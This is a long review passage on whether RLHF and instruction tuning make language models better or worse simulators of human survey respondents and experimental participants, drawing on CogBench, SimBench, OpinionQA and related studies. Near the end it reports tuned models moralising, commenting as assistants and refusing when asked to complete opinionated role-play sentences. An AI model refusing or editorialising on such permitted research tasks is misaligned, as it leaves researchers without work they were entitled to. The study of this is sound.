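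Tjuatja and colleagues made 2,578 pairs of original and altered questions and drew 50 answers to each question from nine models. No model reacted as people do to all five kinds of biased wording, and all nine changed their answers significantly in response to at least some misspellings. The largest base version of Llama 2 was the most human-like.

Biased wording, which sways people, affected the RLHF versions of Llama 2 less than their base models, particularly when the question itself was reworded. The exception was omitting the middle answer option, which affected the RLHF versions more. Misspellings, which don't sway people, also affected them more. Where a misspelling significantly affected both a base model and its RLHF version, the RLHF version had the larger change in 23 of 29 cases, and its change was 81% larger on average.

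People with firm opinions are harder to sway by wording, but in seven of the nine models, the spread of answers, a measure of uncertainty, was unrelated to how much the wording changed them. Tjuatja and colleagues took the human pattern from earlier research and did not put the altered questions to people themselves, so they could check the direction of each effect but not its size.

Work on economic decisions has also found biases that don't match people's:

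- *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo judged the probabilities of gains more rationally than people do and the probabilities of losses less rationally.
- *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) mapped which gambles a tuned Gemma model preferred. Neither the classic theory of rational choice nor prospect theory, the standard account of how people depart from it, captured the pattern.
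- *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), a review, reports that models discount future rewards more steeply than people and respond more to nudges, yet choose more consistently in gambling tasks.

Averaging such results could make a model look roughly as rational as a person even if it were wrong about nearly every individual decision. So one paper can be right that tuned models are biased, and another can be right that they are unlike people. Showing that tuning makes models more human-like requires evidence that the same things sway both models and people, and by about the same amount.

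### Tests on which RLHF brings models closer to people

Coda-Forno and colleagues built CogBench from seven psychology experiments. In one, the participant pumps up an imaginary balloon, earning a reward with each pump but losing all the rewards if it bursts. In another, the participant repeatedly chooses between two options whose payoffs sometimes switch, and states after each choice how confident they are. The experiments yield ten measures of behaviour, such as willingness to take risks. Models trained with RLHF were 11.7% closer to people, measured by the distance between each model's ten values and the human averages.

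The figure is an average over 35 quite different models. The RLHF group included GPT-4, while the other group included many versions of Llama 2 that developers had adapted for long documents or programming, so the groups differed in more than RLHF. The results are less clear for the matched pair that the paper discusses in most detail, the largest Llama 2 base model and its RLHF version. In the balloon task, where models tended either to take no risks or to risk everything, the two performed equally well but took opposite approaches to risk. The base model was also impatient for rewards, while the tuned one was far-sighted. None of the seven best-known models behaved like people on most of the measures.

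Some of the gain probably comes from greater competence. The payoff task measures how well a participant's confidence tracks the quality of their choices, and only models that could do the task showed much of this ability. RLHF improved it considerably, even after adjusting for several models sharing the same base. A model that can't follow an experiment will be far from the human average on this measure, and almost any training that helps it follow instructions will bring it closer.

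This also helps to explain why researchers from the same group later reached the opposite conclusion with Psych-201. In CogBench, the model takes part in the experiment and always gives its most probable answer, so the test compares one fixed pattern of behaviour with the average person. Psych-201 instead scores how well the model predicts each person's responses, including unusual ones. Tuning can move a model's typical behaviour closer to the human average while making the model worse at allowing for individual mistakes.

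Contreras Kallens and colleagues tested three versions of GPT-3 on sentence acceptability, subject–verb agreement and knowledge of everyday events, and their result is harder to explain by competence alone. People do make agreement errors, such as writing "the key to the cabinets are missing" because the nearest noun is plural. The researchers found that the RLHF version was the most human-like even in its errors, and that it was more uncertain where people differed more from one another. On these tasks at least, RLHF did not replace human variety with a single correct answer.

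The age of the models probably matters too. An RLHF version of GPT-3 is from the same generation as text-davinci-003, which also made human-like mistakes on trick questions and logical arguments. The original GPT-3 had no training in answering questions about language, so it had much room to improve. Repeating the experiment with a recent base model and its tuned version would show whether RLHF still has this effect when the base model is already good at the tasks.

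### Reading times

Judging whether a sentence is acceptable requires following an instruction. Reading experiments avoid this requirement because the model only has to assign probabilities to words, which is what pretraining teaches it to do. Besides slowing down at unexpected words, people often skip predictable ones altogether, as *Probabilistic Predictions of People Perusing* (2020) explains. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal,

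$$\text{surprisal}(w) = -\log_2 P(w \mid \text{the words before it}).$$

Suppose a model predicts the next word after "She stirred some sugar into her" and gives "coffee" a probability of one half and "soup" a probability of about one in a thousand. The surprisal of "coffee" is then 1 bit and that of "soup" about 10 bits. Many studies have found that reading time rises linearly with surprisal, so "soup" should delay a reader about ten times as much as "coffee". To compare models, researchers use each model's surprisal values to predict how long people spent on every word of a text. Better predictions mean that the model's probabilities are closer to readers' expectations.

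Instruction-tuned models often do worse than base models by this measure, according to *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (2023). This makes sense if tuning shifts a model's probabilities from what a writer is likely to put next, which is what a newspaper reader expects, to what a good assistant should say.

Aw and colleagues found that instruction tuning brought models closer to recordings of brain activity during language tasks, but did not generally help them predict reading times. These results may be compatible because reading-time studies use the probabilities a model assigns to words, whereas comparisons with brain recordings use the activity inside the model. Tuning could improve how a model represents the meaning of a text and still distort its predictions of the next word.

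Base models can also become less like human readers without any tuning. Early studies found that the better a model was at predicting the next word, the better its surprisal predicted reading times. *Language models emulate certain cognitive profiles* (2024) recounts later research which found that large models predict text better but reading times worse. This is probably because they are trained on far more text than any person reads, so they can predict words that would surprise a reader. The mismatch resembles the excess of correct answers among simulated participants, but it comes from pretraining alone. Comparing an old base model with a new assistant would therefore exaggerate the effect of tuning on reading-time predictions.

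*Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) trained language models directly on people's reading times. The models' surprisal then better predicted how long people spend on each word, but the models became worse at predicting the next word.

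## How much of human disagreement survives tuning

People of the same age, income and education still disagree about many things, so a simulated survey has to reproduce how many people give each answer, and a model that always picks the most popular answer will fail. Tuned models tend to understate disagreement. But when asked for percentages, larger tuned models describe populations better than their base models do. This seems to contradict the results from Psych-201, where base models nearly always did better than tuned ones.

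### How SimBench scores a prediction

Hu and colleagues combined 20 datasets in SimBench, covering people in more than 130 countries. The datasets include moral dilemmas, opinion surveys, choices between lotteries, personality questionnaires and ratings of jokes. One part of SimBench has 7,167 questions about broad populations, and the other has 6,343 about narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49. The overall score is the average of the two parts.

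Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models, at 40.80 on the scale where 0 is a uniform guess and 100 is a perfect match. About 19 of every hundred people would have to change their answers to match Claude's predictions, compared with 35 for a uniform guess. Ten models scored below 0. All 45 date from spring 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

Even a model that exactly matched how a population divides would score below 100, because some of the human samples are small. Only about 17 people answered each lottery question. If the population split evenly between two lotteries, a sample of 17 would differ from the true split by about 10 percentage points on average.

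The score depends on a prediction's distance from people's answers divided by $m$, the average distance between a uniform guess and those answers across the whole dataset. Suppose a dataset has two yes-or-no questions, on which people split 52 to 48 and 95 to 5. A uniform guess misses by 0.02 and 0.45, so $m$ is the average, 0.235. The table shows how three invented predictors would score.

| Predictor | Prediction and score, people 52/48 | Prediction and score, people 95/5 | Average score |
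|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55/45: 87 | 60/40: −49 | 19 |
| Tuned model | 80/20: −19 | 90/10: 79 | 30 |
| Uniform guess | 50/50: 91 | 50/50: −91 | 0 |

The tuned model has the best average, although it does far worse than the others on the question that divides people.

### Agreement, disagreement and flat predictions

Hu and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared 13 base models with their tuned versions. They measured disagreement by normalised entropy, which is the entropy of people's answers divided by its highest possible value, so 0 means unanimity and 1 means an even split. Where people largely agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank as disagreement grew, and tuning lowered the score beyond an entropy of about 0.8, which is roughly a 76 to 24 split on a yes-or-no question. Hu and colleagues attribute the losses to training that favours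 a single best answer.

The gain and the entropy have a nearly linear relationship, with a correlation of −0.942. But this appears to describe averages over groups of questions, and averaging removes most of the scatter. Single questions are much less predictable. A regression that included the model, the dataset and the amount of disagreement explained only 17% of the variation in how far predictions were from people's answers.

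A model can also do well on divisive questions simply by spreading its predictions evenly across the answers, whatever the question. In the invented example, the uniform guess beats both models on the first question, and the base model comes close because its predictions are nearly flat too. Between a question that splits people evenly and one on which almost everyone agrees, the base model's prediction moved by only five percentage points, while the tuned model's moved by 10 and people's answers by 43. Part of the base models' advantage may therefore come only from their flat predictions.

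The published results partly support this suspicion. In the regression, base models' predictions were about 0.25 closer to people's answers in total variation distance when people were evenly split than when they were unanimous, while tuned models' predictions were 0.10 further away. A uniform guess would also be closer on an even split, by 0.5 on a question with two options. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B scored only 1.21 overall, so on average it was hardly closer to people than a uniform guess. Some base models did better, such as OLMo-2-32B, which scored 15.90. Comparing each base model with a uniform guess at every level of disagreement would show how much of the advantage is real.

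### Why the larger tuned models come out ahead

The full results include 13 base models with a tuned version of the same size.

| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.34 | 27.61 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.21 | 16.56 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.27 | 23.76 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 15.90 | 18.32 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5.53 | 18.33 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.92 | 20.75 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 13.83 | 9.59 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.66 | 18.62 |
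| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.12 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.75 | 6.36 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.56 | −21.36 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.65 | −1.91 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.84 | −12.04 |

Tuning raised the score in seven of the eight pairs with at least 12 billion parameters and lowered it in all five smaller pairs.

However, each comparison changes both the tuning and the way answers were obtained. The tuned models output percentages for the whole group, while the base models' answers came from the probabilities they assigned to each answer letter.

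Hu and colleagues also tested tuned models using letter probabilities. Every tuned model scored worse that way, and many scored far below 0. If the study had used letter probabilities throughout, base models would probably have scored better in most of the comparisons, as they did in Psych-201. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Tuned models put too much probability on one answer, but the larger ones can still give a fair estimate of how a population would divide.

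The results don't show that tuning taught them to do this. A base model might also be able to state percentages if the prompt contained a few worked examples. If it then did as well as its tuned version, the gain would come from asking a different question. The models also ran slightly differently, because the researchers compressed the base models to fit on one graphics card. In their check on a tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama, the strongest compression lowered the score by about three points on the SimBench scale, much less than the 15-point gap between the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-70B.

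Small tuned models may do badly because they are poor at producing sensible percentages. OLMo-2 allows a partial test, since the benchmark includes versions from intermediate stages of its tuning.

| Size | Base | After learning from examples | After direct preference optimisation | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2.56 | −11.36 | −19.62 | −21.36 |
| 13 billion | 13.83 | −20.54 | 9.42 | 9.59 |
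| 32 billion | 15.90 | 11.28 | 19.80 | 18.32 |

All the tuned versions stated percentages, so comparisons among them are cleaner than comparisons with the base model. In the two larger sizes, training on examples left the model worse than the base model, and preference training then improved it, by 30 points in one case. Preference training made the smallest model worse. If preference training only removed disagreement, the larger models should have got worse too. They may have improved because they learned to follow the unusual request for percentages, and this gain could outweigh a loss of variety.

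Hu and colleagues tried to separate these two effects with a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of tuning into a part that works through the spread of a model's predictions and a part that does not. One regression estimated how much tuning narrows the predictions. Another estimated how the score depends on tuning and on that spread. Both took account of the amount of human disagreement, the model family and the dataset. The total effect of tuning is

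$$6.46 + (-0.11 \times 15.60) \approx 4.7 \text{ points},$$

where 6.46 is the direct effect, −0.11 is the change in the normalised entropy of the predictions, and 15.60 is the number of points that the score rises for each unit of entropy. Without rounding, the narrower predictions cost 1.74 points and the net gain is 4.72.

They suggest that the direct effect comes from following instructions better, including the description of the population. That is plausible, but every tuned model also stated its percentages, so the 6.46 points include any benefit from that change of method.

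The estimate of −1.74 also averages over a great deal of variation. The regression assumes that, other factors being equal, spreading out a prediction has the same effect on every question. In the invented example, moving the tuned model's predictions 10 percentage points closer to an even split would add 43 points on the first question and subtract 43 on the second. An average of −1.74 can therefore come from large losses on divisive questions and nearly equal gains on the rest. A researcher who simulates only divisive questions could see a much larger loss.

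Knowing more facts does not seem to make models worse at describing people. SimBench scores correlated more closely with MMLU-Pro than with users' ratings of chatbots (0.71) or competition mathematics (0.48), though eight models are too few for the exact figures to mean much. Reasoning for longer made little difference. GPT-4.1's score fell from 34.55 to 33.11 when it was prompted to think step by step, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 40.80 to 39.46 when it could reason before answering.

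More specialised tuning produced a different pattern. Centaur, a version of Llama-3.1-70B trained on Psych-101 (the predecessor of Psych-201), scored 8.54, above the base model's 1.21 but well below the ordinary tuned version's 16.56. Like the base models, it did better on questions that divided people more. The 8-billion-parameter Centaur scored 14.50, whereas the ordinary tuned Llama of that size scored slightly below 0.

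### Unpopular beliefs and narrower groups

The five best models predicted answers to opinion surveys fairly well, but did worse when people had to choose between lotteries or decide whom to save in an accident. They did worst, often worse than a uniform guess, on conspiracy beliefs, Machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate others) and how funny people find jokes. Hu and colleagues think alignment training may stop models from simulating views that developers discourage.

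This explanation fits Machiavellianism better than it fits jokes in general, though one of the jokes makes fun of feminists, and a model trained to avoid giving offence might underestimate how many people laughed at it. But all five models are tuned, so their failures alone can't show that tuning is responsible. GPT-4.1's score of 61.9 on a questionnaire about authoritarian attitudes was also an exception, since developers presumably don't encourage those attitudes either.

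The scoring method may explain some of the very low scores. When people's answers in a dataset are close to an even split, the divisor $m$ is small, so even a modest error produces a score far below 0. The regression mentioned above used the plain distance instead and covered base and tuned models together. By that measure, conspiracy beliefs were slightly easier to predict than answers to Afrobarometer, a public survey in 39 African countries, and only the jokes were much harder to predict.

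For the survey questions, the researchers also asked the five models to predict the answers of people who shared one characteristic. All five did 1.3 to 4.6 points worse than when they predicted the general population's answers to the same questions. The average drop was 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they were, 5.0 for political affiliation or ideology, 1.5 for age and 1.2 for gender.

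These losses are probably close to the worst case, because Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differed most. Tuned models predicted these groups' answers imperfectly, but their base models, answering by letter probabilities, did worse. On the questions about narrower groups, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B was 0.300 away from people's answers and the tuned version 0.246. The gap between the two versions was wider than on the questions about broad populations. The larger versions of Llama and OLMo-2 showed the same pattern.

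### Whether simulated people have ideas of their own

A simulated population could match a survey's percentages even if each simulated person drew answers at random from the same pool. Real people disagree partly because they have different and fairly stable ideas. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) tested whether simulated people also have such ideas, using ten open models with 7 billion parameters.

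In one task, participants chose the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation", and later chose again. If everyone drew from the same pool of colours, one person's two choices would typically differ as much as two people's choices do. If people have their own ideas, each person's choices should be closer together. For each word, the measure of diversity is

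$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_s \frac{|\text{internal}_s - \text{population}_s|}{\sqrt{2}},$$

where $n$ is the number of people, "internal" is the distance between the colours that person $s$ chose, and "population" is the average distance between different people's colours. Distances follow a standard scale of how different two colours look. The human average was 15.82, equivalent to a gap of about 22 units between the two distances.

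No model came close to the human average. Preference-trained models scored an average of 0.495 lower than the models they were paired with. This difference is statistically significant but only about 3% of the human average. Most of the gap between the models and humans existed before preference training.

The comparison provides little evidence about base models because most of the "non-aligned" models had already been instruction-tuned. The only true base model, Llama 2, gave so many invalid answers that Murthy and colleagues excluded it from both tasks. In two of the pairs, different developers had tuned the models from the same base, so the models differed in more than preference training.

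The second task was to judge which of two things is more like a third, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. The researchers estimated the probability that a population held more than one concept of each animal or politician. For people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians, about whom one would expect more disagreement. For most models it was very low, and preference training lowered it by 0.079 on average. A few models without preference training reached the human level. But the models generally showed no more variety about politicians than about animals, and some showed slightly less.

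Two people chosen at random gave the same judgment about half the time, and two simulated participants agreed about as often or less. But people fell into groups that shared a way of seeing things, and simulated participants rarely did. A researcher who looked only at the rate of agreement could mistake the random variation among simulated participants for human diversity.

Attempts to add variety had the same weakness. Murthy and colleagues simulated different participants by placing different texts before the question. Some texts described a person's race, gender, home town, age and occupation, while others were unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, sometimes with the words shuffled. The unrelated and shuffled sentences increased diversity more than the descriptions did. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random, increased diversity less than changing the prompt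 did.

The formula for colours may help to explain why scrambled encyclopaedia sentences seemed to make a model more like a population of Americans, which would be a strange effect. The formula averages the size of each gap, regardless of direction, so a model that picks colours at random will score above zero. Its two choices will sometimes be much closer together than average and sometimes much further apart.

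Models could also be more varied than people on some words. For "optimism", people chose many colours and models only a few, but for "skin", some models chose a wider range of tones than people, who mostly chose light ones. In a single diversity score, the extra variety for "skin" would partly offset the missing variety for "optimism", even though neither matches what people do.

### Ten answers to the same question

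Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured variety more simply, by counting how many different answers a model gave when asked the same question ten times. On the first 200 questions of TruthfulQA, the base version of Qwen3-14B averaged 9.26 different answers per question and the tuned version 3.58. The tuned model gave what counted as the same answer all ten times on 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1% for the base model.

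"Different" here refers mainly to wording, because two answers counted as the same if they shared enough pairs of adjacent letters. When Liu grouped a tuned model's answers to the full set of 790 questions by meaning instead, the share of questions with only one answer rose from 40% to 79%. On 322 questions, the model varied its words but not its meaning. For example, it answered all ten times that swallowed watermelon seeds pass harmlessly through the body.

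The count also depends heavily on answer length. With answers of at most 40 tokens, the tuned Qwen model averaged 3.02 different answers on a sample of 50 questions. With up to 200 tokens, it averaged 8.30, close to the base model's average on the larger set. Longer answers have more room to differ in wording, so the higher count doesn't mean that the model's opinions were more varied. Still, the fall from 9.26 to 3.58 applies to short answers and shouldn't be quoted as a general measure of lost diversity.

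Other models lost much less. The table shows the average number of different answers out of ten at each stage of tuning. No intermediate version of Qwen is available.

| Model | Base | After learning from examples | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 9.26 | – | 3.58 |
| Mistral-7B, tuned as Zephyr | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned as Tulu 3 | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |

Liu concludes that preference training causes the collapse, because the number of questions on which the Mistral model repeated itself all ten times rose from zero out of 200 to three (1.5%) after it learned from examples and to eight (4%) after preference training. But the average number of different answers fell by about as much in the first stage as in the second. In Tulu 3, variety fell slightly in the first stage and mostly came back afterwards, so the final model did not differ significantly from its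 base model. The choice of training data and methods seems to matter more than whether a model has had preference training.

Developers also want to remove some of this variety. TruthfulQA's questions have correct answers, and an assistant that gives the correct one every time has become more truthful. Liu is concerned with detecting mistakes, which programs often do by asking a model the same question several times and treating disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. This method fails if the model repeats a falsehood every time. The study has no human participants, so it can't show whether a model simulates the variety in ten people's answers. A base model that gives nine differently worded answers out of ten could still miss the misconceptions that people hold, or give them too often.

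### Groups that agree too often

Simulated people can also stop disagreeing when they talk to each other. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, simulated groups repeated 100 real online discussions of the Wason selection task. Participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and choose which to turn over to test a rule. If the rule is that every vowel has an even number on the back, they should turn over the vowels and the odd numbers. Many people also pick an even number, which can't disprove the rule.

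Each simulated participant started with the answer a real participant had given before the discussion, so the simulation began with the variety found in human answers. The experiment tested how much of that variety would remain. The same DeepSeek model played all the participants, either in its ordinary chat mode or in a mode that reasons before each reply.

How often the real groups agreed depends on how one counts silent participants. About a fifth of the real participants never posted a message, while simulated ones almost always did. Full agreement occurred in 24% of the real groups if a silent person's last recorded choice counts as their final answer, and in 57% if only those who posted count. The fairest comparison uses the 45 groups in which everyone spoke. Of these, 51.1% reached full agreement, compared with 85.2% of their simulated counterparts in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning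 mode.

In chat mode, conversation produced most of the agreement. Only 31% of the 100 groups ended with identical answers when the simulated participants could not see each other's messages, compared with 87% when they could. Seeing messages also raised the share that agreed on a wrong answer from 4.7% to 32%. In reasoning mode, 91% agreed without seeing any messages, always on the correct answer. These participants had mostly abandoned their assigned beliefs and solved the puzzle, so their agreement looks more like the hyper-accuracy of simulated trivia players than like persuasion.

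Replacing the letters and numbers with ordinary words, such as "maple" and "lantern", made the familiar solution much harder to recognise. In reasoning mode, the share of groups that agreed on the right answer fell from 84% to 24.7%, while the share that agreed on a wrong one rose from 12% to 74%. Groups can therefore agree excessively even when their answer is wrong. The study reports no results for a base model, so it is unclear whether tuning causes this.

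The subjective task, on which simulated groups agreed less than people did, was a small follow-up. Simulated participants repeated a Japanese classroom discussion among 20 people in five groups about the ethics of using AI in hiring. They changed their opinions less readily than the students had.

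## Opinion surveys and the groups that models represent

Survey researchers ask mostly about votes, values and preferences, and these questions have no correct answers. If a tuned model misrepresents what people think of divorce or the president, it can't be because the model corrected their mistakes. Opinion surveys therefore show whether tuning makes models less human-like even where it can't make them more factually accurate.

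### Silicon samples from a base model

*Out of One, Many* (2023), by Lisa Argyle and five co-authors, popularised the idea of replacing survey respondents with a language model. The study used the original GPT-3. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an early base model with little alignment training. Argyle also co-wrote the later paper.

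Argyle and colleagues used answers from participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, to write a short first-person backstory for each person. The backstories included details such as race, gender, age, party, ideology and church attendance. The researchers then had GPT-3 continue a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for" and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the two main candidates. The simulated respondents, one for each real participant, make up a silicon sample.

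The backstories correct for the fact that people who write on the web are not a cross-section of voters. The share of people who cast a vote $V$ is

$$P(V)=\sum_B P(V\mid B)\,P(B),$$

where $B$ is a backstory. A representative survey supplies $P(B)$, the mixture of people in the population. The model only has to supply $P(V\mid B)$, the way each kind of person votes.

GPT-3 gave Mitt Romney 39.1% of the two-party vote in 2012, compared with 40.4% among the real respondents. It gave Donald Trump 43.2% in 2016, when respondents gave him 47.7%, and 47.2% in 2020, when they gave him 41.2%. Its training text ended in 2019, so it can't have included the 2020 result. However, the backstories included each person's party, which makes most American votes fairly easy to guess. GPT-3 did poorly on independents who leaned towards neither party.

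Argyle and colleagues call the property that a silicon sample needs algorithmic fidelity. The relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in the model's output should mirror those in the corresponding human groups. They set four conditions:

- People can't tell the model's answers from human ones.
- Readers can infer from an answer what sort of person gave it.
- The answer follows naturally from the backstory in form and content.
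- The answers show the same relationships between opinions, demographics and behaviour as human data.

They set no numerical threshold, and they expect researchers to establish fidelity separately for each model and topic. To test the first two conditions, they asked GPT-3 for four words describing Democrats or Republicans and mixed its lists with human-written ones. Evaluators judged 61.2% of GPT-3's lists and 61.7% of the human lists to be human-written. The evaluators guessed the writer's party correctly for 52.2% of GPT-3's lists and 59.5% of the human lists, against 33% by chance.

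In the test of the fourth condition, GPT-3 received eleven of a person's survey answers and predicted the twelfth. The strength of the association between pairs of answers, measured from 0 to 1, differed from the human figure by only 0.026 on average. This is impressive, but each prediction relied on eleven real answers from the same person. A researcher simulating a new survey would need the model to produce many consistent opinions from a few demographic details.

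### Three ways for a simulated survey to fail

A silicon sample can have the wrong average, too little spread, or the wrong differences between groups, and each of these can occur without the others. As an invented example, suppose people say whether they agree that immigration is good for their country, scoring 0 for "disagree", 1 for "hard to say" and 2 for "agree". Half of them are under 40.

| Sample | Average | Standard deviation | Lead of under-40s over others |
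|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.8 |
| Simulation with a shifted average | 1.3 | 0.87 | 0.8 |
| Simulation with too little spread | 1.0 | 0.63 | 0.8 |
| Simulation with wrong group differences | 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.0 |

In the simulation with too little spread, 60% of simulated respondents answer "hard to say", compared with 20% of real people. The difference between the age groups' average answers is correct, but Cohen's d is 1.6 instead of 1.0 because it divides that difference by the spread within the groups, which is too small. A researcher would conclude that age divides people more sharply than it does. In the last simulation, the answers of the population as a whole match perfectly, but the difference between the young and the old is missing.

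Data that look realistic can therefore mislead researchers. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Bisbee and colleagues, which found that synthetic answers can resemble human ones statistically and still lead to substantively different conclusions.

### Whose opinions tuned models resemble

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built the OpinionQA dataset from 15 Pew Research Center polls for their 2023 paper *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions, with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs by measuring the probability each model assigned to each answer letter, leaving out the option to refuse.

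Most of the questions have ordered answers, such as "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" and "not at all". If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that says "a fair amount" is closer than one that says "not at all", but total variation distance treats them as equally wrong. Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which counts how many steps along the scale answers would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The score for a set of questions $Q$ is

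$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{W(D_1(q),D_2(q))}{N-1}\right),$$

where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the two distributions, $W$ is the distance between them and $N$ is the number of options. A perfect match scores 1. In the example, "a fair amount" scores 0.67 and "not at all" scores 0. When $D_1$ comes from a model that has received only the question, with no description of a person, the result is the model's representativeness.

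On most topics, the models agreed with the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree on climate change. Tuning with human feedback tended to worsen the match and shift the models' opinions towards those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. The table shows how well two base models and a tuned one represent people of each political ideology.

| Group | ada (base) | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
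|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The tuned model matches liberals best, but it matches every group less well than davinci does, with the largest drop for the very conservative. AI21's tuned model tilted the same way, with a smaller overall drop. Compared with an earlier version (which may have had some instruction tuning), its score fell by 0.027 for the very conservative and rose by 0.002 for the very liberal.

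Much of the overall loss could come from answers that vary too little. Santurkar and colleagues report that text-davinci-003 tends to express only the dominant view of certain groups, for example giving Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. In an invented example, if people split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four ordered options, a model that always picks the most popular option scores 0.67, while a uniform guess scores 0.83. These scores are close to those of text-davinci-003 and ada, so ada, a very small model, may have scored highest because it gave the answers nearly equal probability.

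Santurkar and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards particular groups. They placed a survey answer or a short biographical statement before the question, or told the model to pretend to be, for instance, a Democrat. Most models moved closer to the group, but only modestly, and none of the problems of representation went away. The political lean also varied by topic, as text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 expressed conservative views on religion. (The tuned models in SimBench likewise lost most accuracy on groups defined by religion or politics.)

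### Correcting for the order of the answers

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, argue that scores like these reveal little about whom a model represents. They asked 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's 2019 American Community Survey and compared the results with the answers of about 3.2 million people. The questions cover topics such as sex, health insurance and whether the person has given birth in the past year. The prompts describe no particular person, so no single answer is correct, but the survey data provide a representative distribution of answers for comparison.

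People split almost evenly on the question about sex, but most answer "no" to the question about giving birth. Each base model's answers were about as spread out on one question as on the other, which suggests that the content of the questions had little influence. The letters labelling the answers had much more. All the models were substantially biased towards whichever answer was labelled A, and this bias was about as strong in tuned models as in base models.

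The correction separates a preference for a letter from a preference for an answer. For a question with two options, it takes three steps:

1. Ask the question with "yes" as A and "no" as B, and read the probability of each letter.
2. Ask it again with "no" as A and "yes" as B.
3. Average the probabilities that each answer, not each letter, received.

With an invented model, the results for the question about giving birth might look like this.

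| Order | A | B | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" first | 70% | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| "No" first | 72% | 28% | 28% | 72% |
| Average | 71% | 29% | 49% | 51% |

The model chooses A 21 percentage points more often than an unbiased model would. In the original order alone, it would appear to represent a population in which most people had recently given birth. After averaging over both orders, its answers are split almost evenly. Averaging preserves a real preference, since a model that gave "no" 95% in both orders would still give it 95% on average. For questions with more options, the researchers averaged over every possible order, or over a large sample if there were too many.

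After the correction, the base models' answers had a normalised entropy of about 1, the value for a uniform guess, whatever the question or the size of the model. The entropy of the tuned models' answers varied much more from question to question, though it generally remained higher than that of people's answers. Tuning moved the answers away from a uniform guess, but it clearly brought them closer to the census only in models with more than 70 billion parameters. Even GPT-4, the closest to the census, was nearer to it than to a uniform guess on only 6 of the 25 questions.

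A model whose answers are close to uniform guessing will appear to represent whichever group is most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the Pew polls too. Low-income people, moderates, Protestants and Catholics gave the most even answers in their respective categories, and OpinionQA's base models appeared to match these groups best. People over 65 and widowed people gave the least even answers in theirs and appeared to be poorly represented. The evenness of a group's answers can explain both results without any assumption about whose writing was in the training text.

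The shift towards liberals after tuning is harder to explain this way. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that it could be an artefact of answer order, and text-davinci-003 did switch from strongly conservative to strongly liberal when Park and colleagues reversed a list. However, Santurkar and colleagues report that their results held when they changed the order of the options. Before the correction, three tuned Llama models also did not fit the link between how evenly a model spreads its answers and which groups it appears to represent. The objection is therefore less convincing for some tuned models than for base models.

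The correction would also give a perfectly even distribution of answers to a model that always chose A, although it answered with complete certainty each time. A corrected entropy near 1 shows that the content of the options has little influence on a model's choice, but it does not show that the model reproduces human disagreement.

### Negative opinions

Free-text answers avoid the problem with lettered answer choices. Lyman and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of six open models from Google, Meta and Mistral AI by giving them unfinished statements to complete. A prompt might describe a Republican who dislikes Democrats and stop just before that person's opinion of Democrats. The 450 prompts combined identities such as gender, religion and party with liking, disliking or neutrality. GPT-4o classified the replies, and it agreed with human coders about as well as the coders agreed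 with each other.

Tuned models often stepped out of the role. Given the same prompts as base models, they moralised in about 40% of replies and commented as an AI assistant in about two-thirds. Base models did each of these in around 1% of replies or less. Instructing the tuned models to complete the sentence without editorialising reduced the assistant comments to almost a quarter of replies, but outright refusals became more common.

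Even with that instruction, the base models gave an opinion consistent with the prompt nearly 80% of the time, and the tuned models did so about 20 percentage points less often. A third of the prompts specified dislike, and about a third of the base models' replies were negative, compared with 9% of the tuned models'. A silicon sample produced by the tuned models would therefore understate the dislike of people who dislike some group.

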